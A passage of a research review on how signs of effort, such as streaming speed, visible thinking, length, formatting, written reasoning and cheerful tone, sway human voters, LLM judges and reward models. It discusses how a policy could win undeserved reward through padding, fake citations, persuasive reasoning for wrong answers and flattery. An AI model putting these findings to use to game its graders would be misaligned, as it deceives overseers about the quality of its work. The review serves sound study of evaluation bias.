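From March 2026, the site stored up to five recent answers to each opening question from each model. When a question came up again, the site randomly chose whether to replay a stored answer. The developers wanted replays to look like ordinary streaming, so they split each stored answer into about fifteen pieces with short pauses between them. But a server fault ended the pause whenever the other model produced some text. The median replay took 0.3 seconds to appear, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median new answer to the same questions. A replayed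 answer therefore filled its side of the screen almost instantly, usually while the other model was still writing.

Chen and colleagues identified 11,699 answers that the site could have replayed, and it replayed 65% of them. The conversations with these answers produced 1,005 votes that favored one of the two answers rather than a tie. Replayed answers won 22% of the time against new ones. The main estimate, the loss of 25.8 percentage points among answers to the same question, has a standard error of 4.4 points, so the true loss probably lies between 17 and 34 points. That estimate excludes ties, which are common on the site. If a tie counts as half a win, an answer's average score fell by 15.9 points, from about 50% to 34%, which is still a large drop given that replaying an answer doesn't change its text.

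Stored answers probably didn't win less often just because they were worse than new ones, for instance because they had gone out of date. Identical texts also won far less often when replayed (29% against 57%), and dropping date-dependent questions made little difference to the main estimate.

Voters called the same text incorrect more often when it appeared all at once. Relative to the answer beside it, it was also 12 points more likely to be labelled "superficial" and 23 points less likely to be labelled "complete". This looks like a halo effect, but voters chose the labels along with the vote, and may have picked them to justify a preference formed for other reasons. Chen and colleagues make the same point, and propose asking readers how likely a specific claim is to be true before asking for any overall judgement.

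Some of the penalty for replays came from the contrast with the answer beside them. Visitors could also give a thumbs-up to a single answer, and 5.6% of new answers got one when the other answer was also new. The rate was 3.0 points lower for a replay beside a new answer, but only 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay. So people thought less of instant answers even when both answers appeared instantly, but an arena that puts an instant answer beside a streamed one makes the difference look bigger.

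If graders reward visible work, they might also favor answers that take longer to appear. Chen and colleagues tested this in 324,029 conversations in which both answers streamed. They measured how much longer an answer took than the same model usually needed for that much text, because long answers take longer to write and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are both slow and good. They then used only the part of the delay that came from busy days at the model's provider. Doubling the wait changed an answer's chance of winning by between a loss of 5.4 points and a gain of 1.4 points, so a longer wait had no detectable benefit, and any benefit was probably small.

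Longer waits did discourage further use. Doubling the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23%. Slower replies also made people less likely to write again in WildChat, a public collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations. A vote between two answers can't measure this effect when both are slow.

This resembles the labor illusion, in which the display raised ratings at every length of wait but extra waiting did not. Ease of reading could also explain it. Text that appears at about reading speed is easy to follow, whereas a reader who suddenly faces a full page may skim it and miss much of the content. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2025) in which people gave the same texts slightly higher quality ratings when the words appeared a little faster than average reading speed, which was also the pace people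 found most comfortable. Ease of reading would also explain why extra waiting didn't raise ratings, since text that appears more slowly than people read is no easier to follow.

The study cannot separate perceived effort from ease of reading, as its authors say. The instant answers lost 19 points when the two answers were short, 34 when they were of medium length and 48 when they were long. This trend was not statistically reliable, and either explanation could account for it, because a long text that appears instantly is both harder to take in and less believable as fresh work. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment in which the same text appears on the same schedule, either unfolding at a readable pace or arriving mostly in a final burst, and half the readers are told that software sets the pace, whatever the model is doing. Knowing this should shrink the advantage of the text that unfolds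 if readers are giving credit for effort, but not if they just find it more comfortable to read.

Which explanation is right does not matter for a ranking, because a model whose answers happened to come from storage loses votes it deserved either way. It matters a lot for training. A policy cannot control how fast its text appears on a screen, but if voters were rewarding effort, it could get the same reward by putting signs of effort into the text. If voters were only reading more attentively, the result is weak evidence of how they would respond to such signs.

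### Pauses and visible thinking

Laboratory experiments can show whether people take a delay as a sign of thought. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do three tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some wrote new material, such as a slogan, and others asked the model for advice, such as comments on a difficult email. Each person waited either 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every answer, and the rest then streamed at a constant speed.

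People rated the answers at 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The gain is about a third of a standard deviation, and nearly all of it came between 2 and 9 seconds. Usefulness was highest at 9 seconds, at 6.44 compared with 6.19 at 2 seconds, but with seven ratings tested, this result could well be chance. The result for thoughtfulness is stronger, and thoughtfulness is the rating one would most expect a belief about effort to affect. The delay had no detectable effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding or trust, or on how people used the model. The longer wait seems to have made the model look as if it had thought harder.

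Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% described it as the AI thinking or processing, about 45% said it made little or no difference to them, and 14% suspected a technical problem, most often after the longest waits. These results do not contradict those from compar:IA, because Tan and colleagues varied the silence before the first word, while Chen and colleagues measured the time to the last word. People may take a pause before fluent writing as a sign of thought without seeing slow writing the same way.

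Chen and colleagues summarise a 2020 paper by Emir Efendić, Philippe van de Calseyde and Anthony Evans, who found that people judged an algorithm's predictions to be less accurate, and relied on them less, when it took longer to produce them. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort, but they thought prediction should be easy for an algorithm, so the effort did not count in its favour. This fits with what Cho and Schwarz found for art. A pause suggests quality when a task seems to require thought, as career advice does, but suggests that something is wrong when the task seems trivial for a computer. Kupor and colleagues (2014), whom Chen and colleagues also cite, similarly found that observers judging other people favoured an amount of thought that matched the difficulty of the decision.

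compar:IA is awkward for this account. Many of the repeated questions there were very easy, and an instant answer to an easy question should have looked competent. Yet instant answers lost overall. The votes on short answers, where most of the easy questions presumably fall, show a loss of 19 points, but with a standard error of 10 they are just about compatible with no loss at all. Nobody can say from these data whether people expect a machine to take its time over an easy question.

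Many chatbots now show text about what the model is doing while the user waits for a reply. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a situation that had upset them. Two groups saw a pane of "thinking" for five seconds before the chatbot's suggestion. For one group, the pane described an aim to be supportive and validate the person's feelings. For the other, it described an aim to give expert guidance based on evidence. A third group saw no thinking. The same instructions produced the suggestions for all three groups.

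Participants who saw no thinking found the chatbot less warm and less engaging, and thought it was making minimal effort. Those who saw the supportive pane found it warm and caring, and those who saw the expert pane found it competent and trustworthy. The last result makes it hard to read the experiment as a test of displayed effort. The pane described the chatbot's good intentions, which is closer to self-promotion than to showing work, and people's impressions followed that description. Cox and colleagues do show that an answer with no visible preparation can strike people as careless, even when the same process generates the advice.

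None of these experiments tested the plainest written display of effort, a sentence in the answer claiming that the model has checked everything. The labor illusion suggests that people would reward such a claim to some degree. But in Buell and Norton's third experiment, announcing the work had less effect than showing it, and had no detectable effect when the results appeared immediately. Human graders may well reward a bare claim of effort less than long, visible reasoning.

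### Longer answers

Length is the one sign of effort that every answer has. Readers see it before they start reading, and a model can increase it very easily. It is also the hardest sign to study, because a longer answer usually contains more information.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), who also conducted the compar:IA study, analysed PRISM, a survey in which people said what they value in AI models and then rated real answers. They used 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Up to four models had answered each opening question, so they could compare the ratings one person gave to different answers to the same question, controlling for the model and the answer's position on the screen. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.56 more points, the strongest association among the twelve features analysed. Relevance,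 measured by the similarity in meaning between question and answer, came next at 3.69 points, and lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points.

People also rated the answer they had chosen on several qualities, and they tended to rate longer answers as more factual and informative. These ratings had almost no relation to how many numbers and names an answer contained, a rough measure of its specific information. These results don't show that raters mistook length for accuracy, because the survey asked about "factual and informative" in a single item, and a longer answer can be more informative without being more accurate.

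The analysis did not hold quality fixed, and there are several signs that length was part of the quality. In their comments, 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Both shares are probably too low, because the automatic search for such requests missed about four in five of them. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, as one would expect if they were applying a real preference. Length also counted for more when the question was long. The answers, rated in late 2023, were short by today's standards. Half had no more than 57 words, so an extra sentence may often have added useful information, which can't be assumed of an extra paragraph in a long modern answer.

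PRISM also allows a stricter comparison. Later in a conversation, people rated two answers from the same model to the same message, differing only by chance. In these pairs, an answer one standard deviation longer got 1.84 more points, a third of the original figure. However, even two answers from one model can differ in quality as well as length.

More recent votes show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues estimate from about 80,000 votes on compar:IA between streamed answers that an answer 2.7 times as long as its rival won 13.9 percentage points more often, which works out to roughly 10 points for an answer twice as long. These votes don't separate padding from substance either. Nobody asked the voters whether longer answers looked like more work, so treating length as an effort cue is an interpretation, and voters may simply have wanted the detail.

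A sharper test is whether length makes people accept wrong answers. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 questions from a critical thinking test, each with an analysis and a conclusion by GPT-5, and asked them whether each response was correct. For seven of the questions, the researchers had replaced the conclusion with a wrong one but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch.

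Participants caught 25% of the errors in short responses, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones, according to the statistical model that Friedman and colleagues fitted. It helps to turn these figures around and set them beside the correct responses:

| Length of response | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 76% | −4 points |
| Medium | 81% | 46% | 35 points |
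| Long | 80% | 69% | 11 points |

People could not tell right short responses from wrong ones. They did best with medium-length responses, perhaps because these gave enough reasoning to check without tiring the reader. They accepted long wrong responses slightly less readily than short wrong ones, the opposite of what we would expect if length impressed them as a sign of care.

This evidence is thin, however. The 95% intervals for the rate of catching an error are 13% to 42% for short responses, 36% to 71% for medium ones and 17% to 49% for long ones. The researchers also sorted the 15 responses into thirds by word count instead of writing each response at three lengths. Each third therefore had only two or three wrong responses on average, and the medium ones may have contained easier errors. The longest response had only 150 words, so the experiment can't show how well people find a mistake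 in the several pages that a model may now produce.

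## Visible effort and model graders

People respond to displayed effort partly because they watch a progress bar or streaming text while they wait for an answer. A model grader receives the whole answer at once, so the only signs of effort that can affect its score are those in the text, such as length, detail, tidy formatting or written-out reasoning.

### Longer answers

The best-known bias of LLM judges is a preference for long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) sums up the evidence from 2023 and 2024. As a judge, GPT-4 tended to choose the longer of two answers of similar quality, and in one study it favoured long answers even when they were wrong. Researchers in another study argued that longer answers won mainly because they contained more information, so part of the preference may have been justified.

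Two re-tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of answer pairs with verdicts from human experts. They measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict, which was below 0.011 for every judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts, so an unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. On a scale from −1 (always prefers the shorter answer) to +1 (always prefers the longer), three judges favoured the longer answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44). Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12 and GPT-4o scored −0.04, but with so few pairs, the true bias of both could well be zero. All five models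 were also among the 21 that Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested.

The choice of pairs probably explains the difference. MT-Bench answers differ in quality as well as length, and a judge may rely on length only when the answers are otherwise similar. The correlation also combines a judge's bias toward length with any real link between length and quality, so padding could still raise scores even if the correlation is near zero. Norman and colleagues limit their finding to a single set of instructions for comparing answers.

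Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length. Each of the five judges chose the complete version in at least 88% of these pairs. So the judges can recognise completeness, but three of them also reward filler.

More recent judges treat filler differently. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues took 500 questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other, and added filler to either the clearer or the less clear answer. The table shows how often each judge chose the clearer one.

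| Judge | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Typed decision models (median of eight) | 99% | 99% | 94% |

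As the older research would predict, GPT-3.5 Turbo picks an answer more often when it is padded, whether it is the better or the worse one. The five judges from 2026 pick padded answers less often, and padding makes them 10 to 19 percentage points less likely to pick a good answer. Some of these changed verdicts may be correct, because the better answer's main advantage was clarity, which padding can reduce. The prompt also told every judge to ignore length, which may have led the newer ones to penalize long answers.

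The pattern is similar when judges score one answer at a time. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six judges score answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave plain answers 9.12 on average and wordier versions 8.78, and most of the judges scored both wordy and step-by-step versions slightly lower than plain ones. But with plain answers already above 9, the longer versions had almost no room to score higher. JudgeLM, a model fine-tuned for grading, scored a model trained on answers with planted biases slightly higher than one trained on clean answers (8.57 against 8.51), while GPT-4o scored the latter higher (8.86 against 8.46).

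Reward models may have changed in the same direction. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), four of five reward models picked the correct solution to a maths problem 75% to 85% of the time when it was the concise one, but 56% to 71% of the time when it was the verbose one. The fifth, built on the older DeBERTa architecture, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was verbose and 50% of the time when it was concise.

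The newest LLM judges in these tests tend to give padded answers lower scores, though some judges released as recently as 2025 still prefer longer answers when the extra words add nothing. The general claim that LLM judges prefer long answers is therefore out of date.

### What typed decision models add

The comparison by Lukassen and colleagues was mainly about typed decision models. At the median, a judgment from a 2026 LLM judge costs 37 times as much as one from a typed decision model. Each of the eight typed decision models was biased in three to eight of twelve tests, where a bias meant at least 5 wrong reactions per 100 prompts beyond chance. The order of the two answers biased all eight, and a claim that most people prefer one answer biased five, but neither biased any of the 2026 LLM judges.

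Padding was an exception. Padding the better answer biased all five of the 2026 LLM judges, but only three of the typed decision models. Clef Flash was not one of those three, but it still gave credit for padding, as GPT-3.5 Turbo does. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 86% when the worse answer was padded.

The researchers also added invented citations, which make an answer look researched. CALM, an earlier benchmark of judge biases, had found that LLM judges trusted citations, and GPT-3.5 Turbo still did. All the other judges became less likely to choose an answer when it had a citation. With a citation on the better answer, the accuracy of the median 2026 LLM judge fell from 67% to 31%, and that of the median typed decision model fell from 66% to 41%. The judges may have been right to penalize the citations, since they were fake and some were implausible. A test with real citations would be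 needed to show whether judges also penalize honest research.

Typed decision models return probabilities, so researchers can also compare how cues affect close and confident verdicts. In most tests, cues reversed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. However, citations and emotional tone on the better answer reversed even confident verdicts. If a developer uses the probability as a reward, a cue can also change the reward without changing the verdict.

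Replacing an LLM judge with a typed decision model is unlikely to fix its errors. The prompts that changed one kind of judge's verdict mostly changed the other's too, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two.

### Detail and formatting

A longer answer often contains more detail, and some judges seem to reward detail even when it is wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that see an image and compare two answers to a question about it. In the original benchmark, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, and the judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers raised this share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that ignored the image and always picked the more informative answer would score 68% on the original benchmark and 50% on the modified one, so the real judges may have been doing little more than that.

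Evidence from long, detailed research reports is more reassuring. *DEER* (2025) found almost no association between the length of 800 reports and their scores. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), 7.7% of judges' errors came from mistaking organisation, length or formatting for depth. Judges more often erred by grading reports on criteria outside the rubric.

Formatting had the largest effect of the cues Soumik tested. Each pair had the same content, with one version in plain prose and the other with headings, lists and bold text. On the same scale from −1 to +1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 in favour of formatting, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68 and Llama +0.40. GPT-4o was close to neutral, at +0.10. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured formatting even though it gave no credit for filler, so a judge that resists one sign of effort may still reward another.

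### Written-out reasoning

A grader can check reasoning, but not padding. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, examined whether judges do check it. Judges marked answers correct or incorrect, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning behind it. In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23% of them right. The shares below are calculated from the published results.

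| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, answer only | Correct answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The two small judges accepted nearly everything once they saw reasoning. Qwen3-8B was judging its own answers, which might explain why it accepted them, but the Llama model was judging answers it hadn't written. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the reasoning to find errors. They also rejected many more correct answers, perhaps because a small model's reasoning often contains mistakes even when its answer is right.

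A judge that approves everything can look like a good one if most answers are correct. On a set of easy maths problems, Qwen3-8B got 94% of the answers right. Its accuracy at judging those answers rose from 75% to 95% when it saw the reasoning, but it accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers instead of 12.

Every judge, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers when the more capable DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning. Tu and colleagues also edited the reasoning to find out what made it persuasive. Inserting true but irrelevant facts made nearly all judges more likely to reject the answer, and inserting false facts had a larger effect. Reasoning therefore has to be coherent, not just long, to persuade judges, and a capable model can write coherent reasoning for a wrong answer.

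Lukassen and colleagues found further evidence that LLM judges now take reasoning steps into account. They broke the reasoning in the better answer but left its final result intact, which made the other answer better. The 2026 judges switched to the other answer 89% to 97% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### An audit of code grading

Automated tests can show whether code works, so code allows a stricter check on whether judges reward the appearance of thoroughness. Faros AI's *The effort halo* describes an audit of the judge that the company uses to compare coding models. The company made all the measurements itself, and it sells a product based on the same method. Its system grades patches, which are sets of changes to a program. One model writes a weighted checklist for each task, and another scores the patch against it from 0 to 1, without running the code or knowing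 which model wrote the patch.

Faros AI took 217 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro that seven models had attempted, and looked only at the failed patches. Average scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model that wrote the patches. Some of this spread is legitimate, since stronger models' failed patches tend to be closer to a working solution, so the company then compared only patches that had passed none of their tests. The highest-scoring model in this group averaged 0.86, although it solved only 16% of all the tasks. A model that solved 33% scored lower, even though its failed patches looked closer to a solution to human reviewers.

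To rule out differences in ability, the company then compared failed patches that the same model produced with different coding harnesses on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. A harness is the software that shows a model the code and carries out its edits.

| Model | Agentless | Tools | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | not tested | 0.40 |

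Changing only the harness moved the average score by 0.21 for both models. This is a large difference, since Faros AI estimates that a gap of 0.07 corresponds to about ten percentage points of real success rate. Faros AI also compared four newer systems with similar solve rates, between 58% and 68%. Their scores on patches that had passed no tests differed by up to 0.10. The highest-scoring system solved 60% of tasks, and the lowest-scoring solved 66%.

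This comparison controls for quality less tightly than a matched pair would, because a harness affects what the model sees and how it works, and so can affect how good the failed patches are. Passing no tests is also a crude measure of quality, since a patch that solves half the problem may fail every test. Faros AI checked for patches that failed only because of a mechanical fault, such as a broken import, which made up about 1% of the high-scoring failures on SWE-bench Verified. That check would not catch a patch with a sound approach and one serious gap.

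### Why correlation and experiment disagree

Faros AI first suspected that scores were being inflated by features that make code look careful. Models that scored higher than their ability justified tended to write more logging, which records what a program is doing (correlation 0.71), more error handling (0.54) and more comments (0.50). *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) had already raised the concern that comments and variable names might sway judges even when the code behaves identically.

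The company then tested these features on matched pairs. Adding neutral comments to failed patches changed the score by about −0.009. Adding comments that described the patch as correct and complete changed it by +0.003, and removing the model's own comments changed it by −0.006. None of these effects was distinguishable from zero. In another test, a model added about nine lines of logging, four pieces of error handling and five comments to each of 149 failed Python patches, without changing the faulty logic. The average score fell by 0.05. Similar additions lowered scores by 0.07 in JavaScript and TypeScript and by 0.03 in Go.

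The correlations compare models that differ in many ways. A model that writes more logging may also organise its code differently, and the judge may be responding to the organisation. Logging is also too rare to explain the bias, because it appeared in only about 3% of real failed patches, and error handling appeared in about 10%. The correlations may also be unreliable. If they rest on the seven models of the first audit, even the correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.95.

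The experiment shows that a model could not raise its score on this judge by adding extras such as logging, but not whether code that is thorough throughout gets undeserved credit. The largest losses were on checklist items about keeping the patch within the scope of the task, and this penalty may have hidden some credit for looking careful. Logging that a programmer includes where it is useful may also look different from logging that a model adds afterwards.

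Faros AI attributes the remaining bias to each model's "organic coding style", or how it structures a solution, divides up the logic and chooses abstractions. The company calls this an inference, reached by elimination. The audit did not test it directly, which would mean rewriting a failed patch in another model's style while keeping its faults. It also did not measure whether anyone sees the favoured style as showing more effort, so the evidence does not fully support the name "effort halo".

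The bias matters mostly in close comparisons between models. The average score on failed patches still had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the models' real ability. Style also had much less effect on choosing the best of several patches for one task, because a model's style tends to raise or lower the scores of all its patches alike.

### A legal exam with two sets of marks

Legal writing has no automated tests, so only a knowledgeable reader can tell a sound argument from one that only looks sound. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment. The official examining committee marked the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, which was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

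| Author of the judgment | Total out of 100, committee | Total out of 100, GPT-4o | Use of law out of 30, committee | Use of law out of 30, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed three texts that the committee failed. Their scores were much closer on style and language, where GPT-4o gave each text 8 out of 10 and the committee gave 7, 7 and 3. Nearly all the disagreement was about substance. The committee found misapplied and non-existent legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave almost full marks for the use of law.

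Length can account for only a few points of GPT-4o's marks at most. Claude's text was the longest, at over 3,500 words, and got the top mark, but Bielik's text still received 85 even though it was so terse that the committee found it incomprehensible. GPT-4o's marks hardly depended on the quality of the legal work, since it reduced a 29-point gap between best and worst to 5 points and ranked Claude's text above GPT-4.1's. Leniency alone would have raised all three marks without changing the order or the gaps.

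The committee was also impressed at first. Its members thought the drafts looked legally valid but changed their minds after reading them closely. GPT-4o's marks resemble that first impression. But the comparison covers three texts and one judge from 2024, and a newer judge might well catch errors that GPT-4o missed.

### How model graders differ from people

The newest LLM judges and people seem to differ most on length. Voters on compar:IA tended to choose the longer answer, while the 2026 judges marked padded answers down. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the longer answers in the votes mixed padding with useful detail, while the judges were tested on padding alone. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of how verbose a text was correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for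 human raters, so a failure to detect length doesn't explain why the newer judges give padding no credit.

With formatting, the difference is reversed. Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs with identical content, and they chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. Two annotators can't represent users in general, but this direct comparison suggests that some judges reward a tidy, thorough look more than people do.

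Announcing the work helped somewhat on Buell and Norton's travel site but had no measurable effect on Faros AI's judge. In the Faros AI test, the announcement was a code comment, which is very different from a message to a waiting customer, so the result may not apply to a chatbot's claim that it has checked everything.

Weak judges favor answers with fluent reasoning. Strong judges assess the reasoning more critically, but can still accept a wrong answer if the reasoning is convincing enough. With a strong judge, a policy therefore gains little from extra words and more from a convincing argument, whose flaws are also harder for people to spot.

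Workplace research suggested that model graders would keep rewarding displayed effort until developers retrained them. Developers have since released new models, and the response to padding reversed between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the judges of 2026. People can adjust their standards with experience, as employers on Freelancer.com did within months, but a model grader's preferences can change as soon as someone switches to a new version. A cue that fails on one judge may then work on its replacement, and the same answers may be ranked differently.

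## Enthusiastic tone, self-praise and confident claims

A model can sound enthusiastic or confident in a few words, whereas padding and written-out reasoning make a response longer. Based on the workplace research, graders will probably give some credit for both enthusiasm and confidence, but how much will vary considerably between graders.

### Tone in arena votes

Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, separates the effect of tone from the strength of the models by extending an earlier correction for length and formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, developed that correction by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model:

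P(left answer wins) = σ(β(left) − β(right) + Σ γ × z)

Each β is a model's strength. Each z is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, and γ is the weight voters give that feature. The features are answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, z is the difference divided by the sum of the two lengths. Twenty extra tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where z is 0.33, than between answers of 500 and 520, where z is 0.02.

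The corrected ranking uses only the strengths, so it estimates how the models would rank if their answers all had the same style. Length had by far the largest weight. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Arena later added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and the subject matter. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic, excited, encouraging or cheerful. Answers with this label won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral answers lost more often than they won against every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some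 users ask a chatbot to "roast" them and enjoy it.

When the regression included tone, emojis and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Tone alone may not explain these changes, because the regression adjusted for all the style features at once. Arena also reports that positive tone still had a strong effect when the regression left formatting out. This is a weak test, because if cheerful answers also use more formatting, the estimated effect of tone would include some of the effect of formatting.

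If the 64% win rate came entirely from voters overrewarding enthusiasm, an enthusiastic answer could be 0.58 points worse on the Bradley-Terry scale and still win half its votes. But the 64% is not adjusted for model strength, so part of it reflects ability if the better models are also more cheerful. The regression removes that part by estimating a separate strength for each model, but it can't remove differences between answers from the same model. A chatbot may sound cheerful when it has solved the problem and dismissive when it refuses to help, and voters may be responding to the solution or the refusal rather than the tone. Arena acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that positive tone may go with better answers.

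### Tone and model graders

It is harder to tell whether reward models share the voters' taste. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Positive words scored higher than negative ones, as they should for that question. In eight of the ten models, a given difference in positivity also changed the reward more between two positive words than between two negative ones.

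When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, negative words got higher rewards than positive ones, and five of the ten models also switched to being more sensitive to negative words. This suggests that reward models mostly reward words that suit the question, since a general bias toward cheerful words would have kept the rewards for those words higher.

There is slight evidence of a more general bias. Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to find longer answers that maximize the reward from one small reward model. Many of the winning strings contained emojis, and one ended with "Cheers friend!" Answers stressing that the question was subjective also scored well, especially when it was about the worst thing. The researchers think this may reflect a general avoidance of negative sentiment. I would not put much weight on this, because the strings were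 mostly ungrammatical and came from a single reward model.

 The test also concerned what words mean, and a pleasant word is not the same thing as an enthusiastic tone.

LLM judges strongly penalize emotional tones, at least on questions with a definite answer. Lukassen and colleagues tested tone on 150 questions, mostly in maths and science, using the same kind of answer pairs as in their padding test. When the clearer answer had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the share of times the five judges from 2026 chose it fell by 55 to 77 percentage points. The drop was 61 points for GPT-4o and only 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding a tone to the less clear answer made little difference, but the newer judges rarely chose that answer anyway.

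These figures pool the four tones, including anger and cheerfulness. Some rewrites reversed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, so the cheerful versions may have done much better than the average. Like padding, the rewriting may also have made the better answers less clear. The contrast with Arena's voters is still large, and the task probably explains part of it, since math word problems don't call for excitement and many people use Arena to chat.

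### Enthusiasm, flattery and agreement

Arena's "very positive" label covers both excitement about a topic and encouragement of the user. A chatbot can show either one without the other, and it can praise a user without agreeing with them. The rubric in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats praise of the user as sycophantic when it is excessive, unwarranted or poorly calibrated. Calling someone a genius for a trivial contribution gets the worst score. Under this rubric, excitement about the topic would not count against an answer.

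In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) varied warmth while holding agreement fixed. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict, and selected replies that said the poster was. Models then rewrote the replies to be more receptive, which means acknowledging the other person's view, stressing common ground, softening claims and phrasing things positively. The rewrites still said the poster was in the wrong and were about as long as the originals.

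Two hundred people compared original replies with rewrites and rated the quality of each on a 7-point scale. On average, the rewrites scored 1.50 points higher than the originals when the replies were by human commenters, but only 0.13 points higher when they were by models. Participants who thought the person asking was in the wrong liked the rewrites of human comments just as much, so sympathy with that person doesn't explain the preference.

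Rewriting made both kinds of reply much more receptive, so the difference in ratings probably comes from the originals. Human comments on the forum can be harsh or little more than a verdict. The models' replies were already 1.4 standard deviations more receptive, and participants' preference for a rewrite shrank as the original became more receptive. The rewrites may also have been more fluent than the human comments, which would exaggerate the first result. Either way, extra warmth seems to do little for a model's ratings once its replies are reasonably warm. Arena voters may likewise be penalizing coldness more than rewarding excitement, which would fit the poor results of neutral answers.

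Common measures of social sycophancy can easily confuse warmth with agreement. The receptive rewrites of human comments scored higher on these measures, although 98% of them kept the original verdict. Warmth and agreement can also become linked in a model's behaviour. Isley and colleagues measured whether a model blamed people less when they told the story themselves than when a neutral narrator told it, on a scale where 0.5 means no difference. Instructions to be more receptive moved Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models first wrote a reply and then rephrased it without changing the verdict, they scored 0.48 and 0.50.

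*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people reward agreement itself, using three collections of human choices between answers. An LLM scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user's claim) to 6 (explicitly validates it). The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

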